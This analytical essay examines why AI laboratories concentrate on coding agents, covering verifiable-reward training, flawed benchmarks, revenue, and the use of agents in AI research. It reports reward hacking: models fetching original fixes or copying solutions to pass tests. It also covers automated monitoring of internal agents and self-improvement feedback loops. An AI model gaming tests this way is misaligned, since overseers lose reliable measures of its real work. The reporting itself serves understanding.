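If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the mean reward is 0.25. Each passing attempt therefore scores 0.75 above the mean and each failing attempt 0.25 below it. The update makes the choices in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the six failing attempts less likely, with each passing attempt weighted three times as heavily as each failing one. A common version of the method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, here 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58.

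If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When each attempt passes with probability p, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 90% for p = 0.25 but about 8% for p = 0.01. Laboratories therefore need many tasks that the model can solve sometimes, and harder ones as it improves. Code is unusually suitable for this because GitHub holds an enormous number of past bug fixes.

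### Longer tasks

The same method works on longer tasks, but less efficiently. If an agent takes 200 good steps and then ruins the result with one bad edit, it gets a reward of 0, and the update discourages the good steps along with the bad one. Over many attempts, the good steps should appear more often in attempts that pass, but the model needs many more attempts to learn which steps are good. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck in assigning credit.

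A reward of 0 or 1 also doesn't reflect differences in how well an agent worked. An agent that passes gets the same reward whether it found the fault methodically or by trying random edits. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model compare its own attempts and added a small reward for better debugging, without letting any failed attempt outrank a passing one. This improved results on two coding benchmarks, but the models they trained were much smaller than those behind Claude Code or Codex.

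Code's advantage over other work shrinks as tasks get longer, because tests become inadequate for very long tasks. There are many acceptable ways to build a whole application, and no set of tests written in advance will suit them all. The Qwen Team instead used an agent to inspect the finished program over several rounds and judge it against the request. Training examples chosen this way worked better than the same number chosen at random. But an agent's judgement is only an approximation, and a model in training can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

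### Where tests mislead

Even on short tasks, tests can reject a correct program or accept a wrong one, and training then discourages good work or encourages bad work. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how common these mistakes are in benchmarks, the standard task sets laboratories use to measure progress.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

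In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the project had introduced in a later version. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, which means those tasks were in their training data. Epoch AI's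 *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and the company had withdrawn its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

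There are at least two ways a model can pass a benchmark task without properly solving it. OpenAI's reviewers found that some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were weak enough to let incomplete repairs through. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of roughly 30%, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

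Benchmarks are used to measure models, but laboratories make many training tasks from the same kind of material, with less human review. *SWE-RM* (2025) warns that automated pipelines produce most of the training data and that nobody has checked the quality of the tests.

Training on such tasks can teach a model to cheat. The Qwen Team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor that looked for suspicious behaviour, such as fetching the original repair from the internet. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating then fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The apparent success rate, which counts both, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a laboratory that looked only at test results would have chosen the model that solved fewer tasks honestly.

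Code is easier to check than most work, but good checks still take effort and money. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an agent that lists a task's requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then judges whether the tests enforce them.

### Three explanations for the focus on code

The argument that enterprise spending drives AI autonomy depends on laboratories favouring code because customers pay for it. Amodei's statement that Anthropic optimises its models for business uses supports this explanation.

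A second explanation is that code is easy to check. The Qwen Team reports that tasks made from software repairs have become a major source of synthetic training data for code, and that tests are attractive in practice mainly because software can make and run them in huge numbers. If so, laboratories would train on code because they can check it automatically at scale, whether or not anyone wanted to buy the result.

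Laboratories may also want to speed up their own research, as Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus. OpenAI also had a safety reason to track models' coding ability. In August 2024, its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* connected tests of software engineering with the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. But a company can measure an ability because it is dangerous without wanting to increase it.

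These statements can't settle the question, because executives have reasons to stress different motives to different audiences. Investors want to hear about both revenue and faster research, and customers want to hear that a company builds its models for them. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, gave Bloomberg a less strategic account. She said models could really change how people work in a few areas, and "code happened to be the first one."

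### How Claude Code began

Claude Code started without a plan to sell it to large companies. As Ghaffary reports in *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut* (2026), Boris Cherny developed it as a side project while working in an experimental division of Anthropic that he compares to Bell Labs. He gave his colleagues access, and engineers across the company used the tool for months before its public release in February 2025.

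The tool's popularity surprised Amodei, who asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it. Amodei therefore probably had not ordered it as part of a plan to win business customers or to automate Anthropic's research. But its first users included people who build AI models, and it was helping them with their work before outside customers could buy it.

Cherny's account is better evidence about the product than about the model. A side project could succeed only because Claude was already good at writing code and using tools, so Anthropic must have trained it for such work earlier. The account doesn't explain why Anthropic did so.

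Events after the release are better evidence that customer demand drives the choice. Ghaffary writes that rivals such as OpenAI had to race to catch up, and Anthropic began offering more products for health care, finance and law. If laboratories chose their work only by how easy it was to check, sales at Anthropic or its rivals should have had little effect on what they worked on. The rush suggests that revenue did have an effect, although the rivals may also have learned from Claude Code that this kind of agent was technically possible.

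### Did the training come before the revenue?

Researchers were using tests to train models on code at least three years before coding agents earned large sums. *CodeMidas* (2026) traces the practice to CodeRL, a 2022 system that combined test results with a second model's assessment of each program. The original SWE-bench, which took its tasks from real projects, followed in 2023.

The revenue came later. Anthropic (2025) reports that its total run-rate revenue grew from about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 to over $5 billion by August. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) reports that Claude Code had passed $200 million in annualised revenue by July, and that Cursor's annualised revenue rose tenfold between November 2024 and June 2025, from about $50 million to $500 million.

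Expected revenue could have led laboratories to work on code years before the revenue arrived. GitHub had been selling Copilot, then based on an OpenAI model, since 2022, so laboratories could see that programmers would pay for AI. Companies often invest in a product for years before they sell it, and investors were still covering most of Anthropic's research costs in the first half of 2025.

Training on checkable tasks may have made models useful for programming, which attracted customers whose money then paid for more training. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if a company had planned the whole sequence from the start. An outsider would need to know how much compute each laboratory spent on code each year, and why, to tell the two apart, and no laboratory publishes this.

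### Comparing code with other fields

Mathematics is a useful comparison because it is easy to check but earns little. *SWE-RM* notes that correct rewards are easy to get when training on mathematics, because the model's answer can be compared with a known one. This doesn't require installing a project or running a test suite. But few businesses have research-level mathematics problems they would pay an AI company to solve.

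Progress in mathematics has been extremely fast anyway. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. The original had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced it with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors could have lowered the early scores, but not by enough to explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved under 9% of the solvable ones.

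Models also improved quickly at mathematics, which has few customers of its own. This counts against the claim that demand for coding agents explains why models became good at code. But the models that solve mathematics problems are the same ones that coding customers pay for, and they may have learned to reason partly by writing programs. Laboratories also value the publicity of solving famous problems. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mathematics would have advanced as fast if nobody had bought coding agents.

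Professional work such as legal advice, medical notes and financial analysis has plenty of potential buyers but is hard to check automatically. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $3.7 billion a year on health care applications from companies other than the laboratories, more than on any other category of such applications except coding and general assistants. But no program can determine whether a summary of a patient's history left out something important.

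Models have improved at such work too. OpenAI measures this with GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade models' work on tasks written by experts in many occupations. When the company announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said that reviewers had rated the model's work as good as a professional's, or better, in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, the tasks are single pieces of work rather than long unattended runs, and some of them involve software. Still, the results suggest that models can also improve where a program can't mark the answers.

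Laboratories can also use reviewers in place of automatic checks during training. For example, a laboratory can pay doctors to list what a good patient summary contains, then have another model grade attempts against the list. This costs far more per task than a software test and is easier to fool, but it lets laboratories partly make up for weak checks by spending more. Customer demand may therefore matter more in medicine than in code, because someone has to pay the doctors.

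The table lists these fields alongside the one the laboratories themselves may want most. The benchmarks use different scales, so the scores can't show which field advanced fastest.

| Field | Who pays | Automatic checks | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Businesses, about $34 billion a year | Good on short tasks, weaker on long ones | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-bench Pro, with many faulty tasks |
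| Research mathematics | Few buyers | Good where the answer is known | About 5% to 97.6% in some 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Professional work | Many buyers, including $3.7 billion a year for independent health care products | Weak, so experts grade the results | 38.8% to 70.9% in four months on GDPval |
| Choosing research goals | Mainly the laboratories themselves | Very weak | Large gaps remain, according to Anthropic |

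Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but not at deciding what to pursue. Anthropic wants both abilities, so a difference in demand can't easily explain the gap. Ease of checking can explain it, because feedback on a choice of goal takes a long time to arrive. But choosing goals may be harder for other reasons, and one company's account of its own model is weak evidence.

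### Why buyers prefer work they can check

Ease of checking also affects what businesses buy. Suppose a firm has an agent make 100 software repairs at $5 each, and 80 are correct. If reliable tests identify those 80 at almost no cost, the firm pays $500, or $6.25 for each working repair.

A law firm might use an agent that is also right 80% of the time to review 100 contracts at the same price. To find the 20 bad reviews, a lawyer has to spend an hour on each contract at $200 an hour, which brings the total to $20,500, or about $256 for each good review. The law firm might do better without the agent, even though an equally accurate one is a bargain for the software firm. Real software tests miss some faults, so the true difference in cost would be smaller.

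Menlo Ventures explains the pattern of spending similarly. It attributes the popularity of coding agents and chatbots partly to verifiable results, along with settings where agents can act and routines they can learn.

Ease of checking is therefore a common cause of customers' spending and models' skill. It makes training cheaper, so models improve, and it makes buying safer, so customers spend more. Spending and skill would rise together in code even if the spending had no effect on the skill. That businesses spend the most in the field where agents are best does not by itself show that the spending made the agents good.

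Improvements in coding skill can also lead customers to spend more. When agent traffic jumped after the launch of Opus 4.5, customers were responding to a model that already existed, so their payments could only affect later models.

Spending may still have an effect. One way to detect it is to look for things that customers' money would change but ease of checking would not.

### What revenue still decides

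The clearest of these is the scale of the effort. Eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks would cost $8 million at the earlier example price of $10 per agent run. Tasks ten times as long would cost at least $80 million, almost twice Anthropic's 2023 revenue, and more if the agent had to reread a growing history at every step. A laboratory pays less than the customer price for its own compute, but it may need more than eight attempts per task when a model rarely succeeds. *SWE-RM* also lists long histories and the cost of running test environments as major limits on this kind of training.

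Anthropic's customers now bring in enough revenue to cover its research compute, while Google could pay for its own out of advertising profits. Revenue from coding agents therefore probably matters more to the scale of training at Anthropic than at Google, even if both companies choose code for the same reasons.

Revenue may also affect how long the tasks are. Ease of checking favours short tasks, where tests are easy to run and fairly reliable. Yet laboratories are moving on to projects that take days and that no set of tests can cover, which they would have little reason to do if ease of checking were their only motive. Customers who pay by the token are one likely reason, since a successful long run brings in far more than a short question. The laboratories' own research is another, because experiments on AI models can also run for days. An agent that could do such work would be valuable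 to Anthropic even if the company never sold it.

If no business had ever bought a coding agent, laboratories would probably still have trained models on code, because code is easy to check and they could use the models themselves. But they would have had less compute and less reason to make agents reliable in other people's messy old software. Progress on long tasks would probably have been slower, though there is no good way to estimate by how much.

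Customers also provide feedback that tests can't. The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers, because only they know what they wanted. If a programmer undoes an agent's edit or replies that it fixed the wrong page, a laboratory can turn that reaction into a training signal. The team reports that this kind of feedback improved its model on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. Demand therefore contributes directly to skill, most of all on open-ended tasks, where tests are weakest. But contracts with large companies often forbid a laboratory to train on their data, so the businesses that pay the most may contribute less of this feedback than individual programmers do.

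## Does skill at commercial software work carry over to AI research?

Much of the skill carries over, because a large part of AI research is software work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents write, run and debug experiments much as they write and debug customers' programs. They are far less reliable at choosing worthwhile experiments and judging the results, and businesses seldom buy coding agents for those skills. Nearly all the evidence that agents speed up research comes from the two labs, and outsiders have checked very little of it.

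### Which research tasks resemble commercial work

Epoch AI divides AI model development into six phases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to sort the tasks the company's researchers give agents. The table compares each phase with the closest work that businesses buy, though how closely they match is a matter of judgement.

| Phase | Example in AI research | Closest commercial work | Resemblance |
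| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | Choosing whether to spend a month on a new training method | Choosing which product to build, which customers mostly do themselves | Weak |
| Design | Planning a comparison that would show whether the method works | Planning how to build a feature | Partial |
| Build | Writing training code and preparing data | Writing and changing software | Strong |
| Run | Starting training runs and repairing those that crash | Operating servers and fixing faults | Strong |
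| Analyse | Working out why one model scored higher than another | Finding the cause of a fault | Partial |
| Communicate | Explaining the findings to colleagues | Writing documentation and progress reports | Partial |

Commercial software work can closely resemble AI research. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally need two or three days. A bank could give an agent almost the same problem with its payment servers.

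Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude also judged whether it had succeeded.

OpenAI's researchers mostly use agents for work similar to commercial software work. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August use had grown in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output tokens. Token counts probably understate planning, because an agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence but may need thousands of tokens to write the project's code. Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one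 team stopped holding them.

### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed a similar share for his company in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

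According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 90% for September in its S-1. Anthropic also said that its engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. For the second quarter, it had said the typical engineer merged 8 times as much. If the two figures measured the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months, which is hard to believe as a gain in useful work.

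A few extreme users could explain much of the difference. If nine engineers each produce 8 times as much code as before and a tenth engineer, who runs a fleet of agents, produces 380 times as much, the typical increase is still 8 times but the average is about 45 times. According to Infobae, the prospectus doesn't define a contribution. Anthropic has said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

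Not all of this code speeds up research either. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, work the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Customers buy this kind of maintenance, but it doesn't directly make the next model more capable.

In March, Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff on how much AI helps them. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains.

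METR (2026), an outside review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Staff surveys may exaggerate how much AI helps research, but a company that looks only for full automation could also miss a real acceleration.

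### Faster training code

The clearest evidence of carry-over comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the code to run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

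A business with a slow database could pay for very similar work. The goal is fixed and software can check the result, so the training methods that improve commercial coding should help here too. But Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure isn't a real-world training speed-up, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have probably already removed the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude.

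Even a real 52-fold gain would speed up research as a whole by much less. By Amdahl's law, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. With f = 0.5 and s = 52, research goes 1.96 times as fast. Making the agent infinitely fast would raise this only to 2, because people would still take as long as before to do the other half.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

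In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

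Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AL5 requires an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

"Leading" a task on this scale therefore doesn't mean choosing it. Some business customers, such as Nuro with its overnight runs, already use agents in much this way. The rise to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If much of February's work was just short of AL4, a small improvement could have raised a lot of it to that level.

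Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for this and that having AI systems evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what employees have, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could check figures that for now come only from Anthropic.

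In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or between five and six for each of the 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September. Software does most of the supervision. One system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000 during August. A second system reviews agents' records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. Anthropic's own research therefore depends on the kind of automated approval it sells to customers as auto mode.

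### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is based on OpenAI's own measurements, and the company says people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

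OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than most customers do. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay. At that rate, someone with Uber's $1,500 monthly limit would reach it in two and a half working days. The top 10% of researchers by usage used more than $7,000 a day. For each day of human work, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work.

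Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, fewer than 30 of those successes would have come without help, so the success rate alone would make the agents look about twice as independent as they were. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and these may have been harder than average.

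The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI links this to wider use of Codex but notes that its computing capacity had also grown a lot, so some of the increase would probably have happened without better agents.

### Research without a fixed target

Agents do much worse when nobody has told them what a good result would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differs too much from the data that a model for tabular data relies on. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

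Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on its own tokens and separate credit for experiments. The original authors then graded its two papers as conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly all the technical problems they met. In one case, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and repaired the fault. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the agents would fail had expected them to get stuck on errors. However, the organisers had to repair a fault in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline and asked for a clearer rewrite.

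The agents failed mainly in judgement. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. They tested promising ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, dropped the ideas when those tests failed, and presented the negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both had more than half of their token budget left at the end.

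Training on code may encourage agents to treat a failed experiment like a failed software test, which would lead them to throw away good ideas. A program that fails a good test has something wrong with it, but an idea that fails a small experiment may have failed only because the experiment was too small. Suppose a new method raises a model's success rate from 50% to 60%. With 20 trials of each method, the new one will look no better than the old one about 32% of the time. With 500 trials of each, this will happen less than 0.1% of the time.

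The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is limited. They used only two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had written the answers, and they may have favored approaches like their own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when it tried one of the questions in Codex, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude. Both laboratories have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of the development of leading models depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving scores on known measures, the two rejected papers matter less.

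Agents have done much better when the target was fixed. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much it recovered of the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those results were 60 and 80, a method that reached 70 would recover 50% of the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

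The agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond ordinary programming. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on smaller decisions. It took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had made a choice that led the work off course, and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 about five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

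Claude is therefore getting better at avoiding the mistakes people make, but this doesn't show that its judgement is better overall. If the 20% figure also applies to Mythos Preview, the model's suggestions would be better half the time only if more than two thirds of researchers' decisions were poor.

### Why progress doesn't yet sustain itself

Agents could speed up research without causing runaway progress. To show what runaway progress would require, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, these make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. For each of these three effects, the paper uses an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

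The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If it is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or compute. If it is less than 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless staff or compute keeps growing.

In one analysis, acceleration sustains itself only if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The analysis roughly estimates the gain since coding agents came out at 9% per point, which puts the feedback loop at about 0.6 of the strength it would need.

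With a loop of this strength, an initial improvement of 1 leads to another of 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of 2.5. Laboratories could therefore get much more from the same first advance than they would without AI, even though the gains eventually fade.

The 9% estimate is uncertain because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's first trial showed that such reports can be badly wrong. If engineers exaggerate, the loop is weaker than 0.6. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

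Limited compute could keep the loop weak even if agents improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An agent that writes an experiment in a minute still has to wait for chips to run it. More efficient code would reduce the compute needed, but only for the parts that agents can improve. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute. If agents reduce one of them to 5, the total falls from 100 to 55, and further improvements to that process can save at most another 5 units.

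Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that make AI useful in the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ability, so a laboratory's research could accelerate even if its models improved little at most of the work businesses do. Commercial coding overlaps with the narrow ability more than most other work does, because both include many tasks that software can check.

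### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic uses each Claude model to build the next one, a process it calls "closing the loop". According to Infobae's account of the S-1, Claude helps with experiments, training data, automated evaluations, safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. Anthropic says this has led to advances that let it train and run models with less compute, and describes the process as one of its greatest structural advantages.

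These statements also help sell Claude Code, since they present Anthropic as the product's most successful user. The company also concedes that several of its operating figures have not been independently verified. The S-1 is good evidence that Anthropic intends to use coding agents to develop AI, but much weaker evidence of how much this has sped up its research.

In its amended S-1 of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the warning is about future models. Anthropic hadn't found that any current model exceeded the threshold, though it was still evaluating data. It admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately.

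A company has a legal reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so the warning may not be a confident forecast. The admission about late detection still matters, because if Anthropic can recognise an acceleration only months afterwards, its finding about current models could turn out to be wrong.

Anthropic said it doesn't currently expect it could safely let Claude design and create new leading models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It is considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks, to keep people in control of development.

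### Did commercial products add anything?

AI laboratories could have used coding agents for research without selling them. Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Code before its release, and *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before the public can. The argument that enterprise spending drives AI autonomy therefore holds only if customers contributed something that internal use couldn't.

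Usage data is one candidate, but AI companies limit training on business customers' data. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred it from training models on business customers' content. OpenAI said it didn't train on data from its API or business plans unless the customer opted in. Both companies had looser terms for individuals. In 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its individual plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code, and OpenAI used individuals' data unless they opted out.

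Under those terms, Anthropic gets revenue but no training examples when a bank's engineers use Claude Code to repair a payment system, while it may get both from a freelance programmer on a $200 plan.

A laboratory can learn from customers without training on their data. If a large customer complains that agents keep failing at migrating old databases, the laboratory can build its own practice tasks of that kind. Such practice may also help with research, because an agent that has learned to work with unfamiliar, badly documented software should cope better with a broken experiment. Commercial work includes more old systems and obscure tools than any one laboratory has.

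Laboratories' internal use of coding agents produces data closer to AI research than customers' use does. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own research and engineering agents in August. No customer contract limits what it can learn from them, and its researchers can see which experiments later proved useful. To measure what customers add, a laboratory could train two models with the same compute, give only one tasks based on commercial problems, and compare their performance on research. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison.

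Commercial software work contributes to AI research most clearly by bringing in money. Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual AI companies. Agents also make the extra compute more valuable by preparing more experiments to run on it.

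Revenue from customers also helps fund the laboratories' own heavy use of agents. A thousand researchers each using $600 of tokens a day would use about $150 million worth a year at customer prices, excluding the cost of experiments. OpenAI pays less than that for its own tokens, but it still has to buy the chips that generate them.

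## Does caution in other sectors slow the development of autonomous agents?

Caution among buyers in law, medicine and customer service has probably done little so far to slow the development of autonomous agents. Anthropic has had more demand than it could serve, and the laboratories' own safety and security problems caused the longest halts to training in 2026. Lasting caution could matter more towards 2030, because Anthropic has ordered computing capacity that revenue from coding customers alone may not cover.

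### How cautious other buyers are

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents beyond experiments and pilots in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

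These figures include agents that work on software and computer systems, so they overstate adoption elsewhere. Across all respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). Software engineering's share is close to those of IT and knowledge management, even though it attracts far more money. The survey measured how many organisations were scaling agents, not how much they spent, and it covered coding agents in a separate question. About a fifth of all respondents were scaling coding agents, as were 31% of those at large organisations.

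Adoption can be low for reasons other than caution. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and a firm that sees no profit from a tool has reason to hold back even if it trusts the tool. Some respondents (20%) also said running costs had limited their use of AI. But 60% expected to invest more over the next year, and respondents in pharmaceuticals, insurance and banking were the most likely to expect this.

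There is less evidence on particular professions. In law, Menlo Ventures reports that Harvey and Legora, which sell AI to law firms, have rebuilt their contract review around agents. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented, so a careful firm still has someone check the result. In health care, businesses spend $3.7 billion on independent applications, about a ninth of what they spend on coding. The law requires some of the caution there. Since 2025, for example, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

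Companies have gone further with AI in customer service. Respondents to McKinsey's survey named service operations among the areas where AI had most often cut costs. But companies can change their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people, then began hiring people again in 2025 because service quality had suffered.

A cautious sector may still buy coding agents, as banks do. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 39% of respondents from hospitals, health insurers and similar organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with a coding agent. Only technology companies had a higher share, at 41%. The health care figure comes from just 47 people, but it suggests that a hospital can keep agents out of patient care and still pay for autonomous coding agents in its IT department.

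### If half of non-coding spending disappeared

If caution outside software halved business spending on AI applications other than coding, total AI spending would fall by about 12%. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion a year on AI applications, including $34.0 billion on coding, which leaves $43.3 billion for everything else. Losing half of that would reduce total spending by $21.7 billion, from $176.8 billion to $155.1 billion, which is still 4.7 times the previous year's $33 billion.

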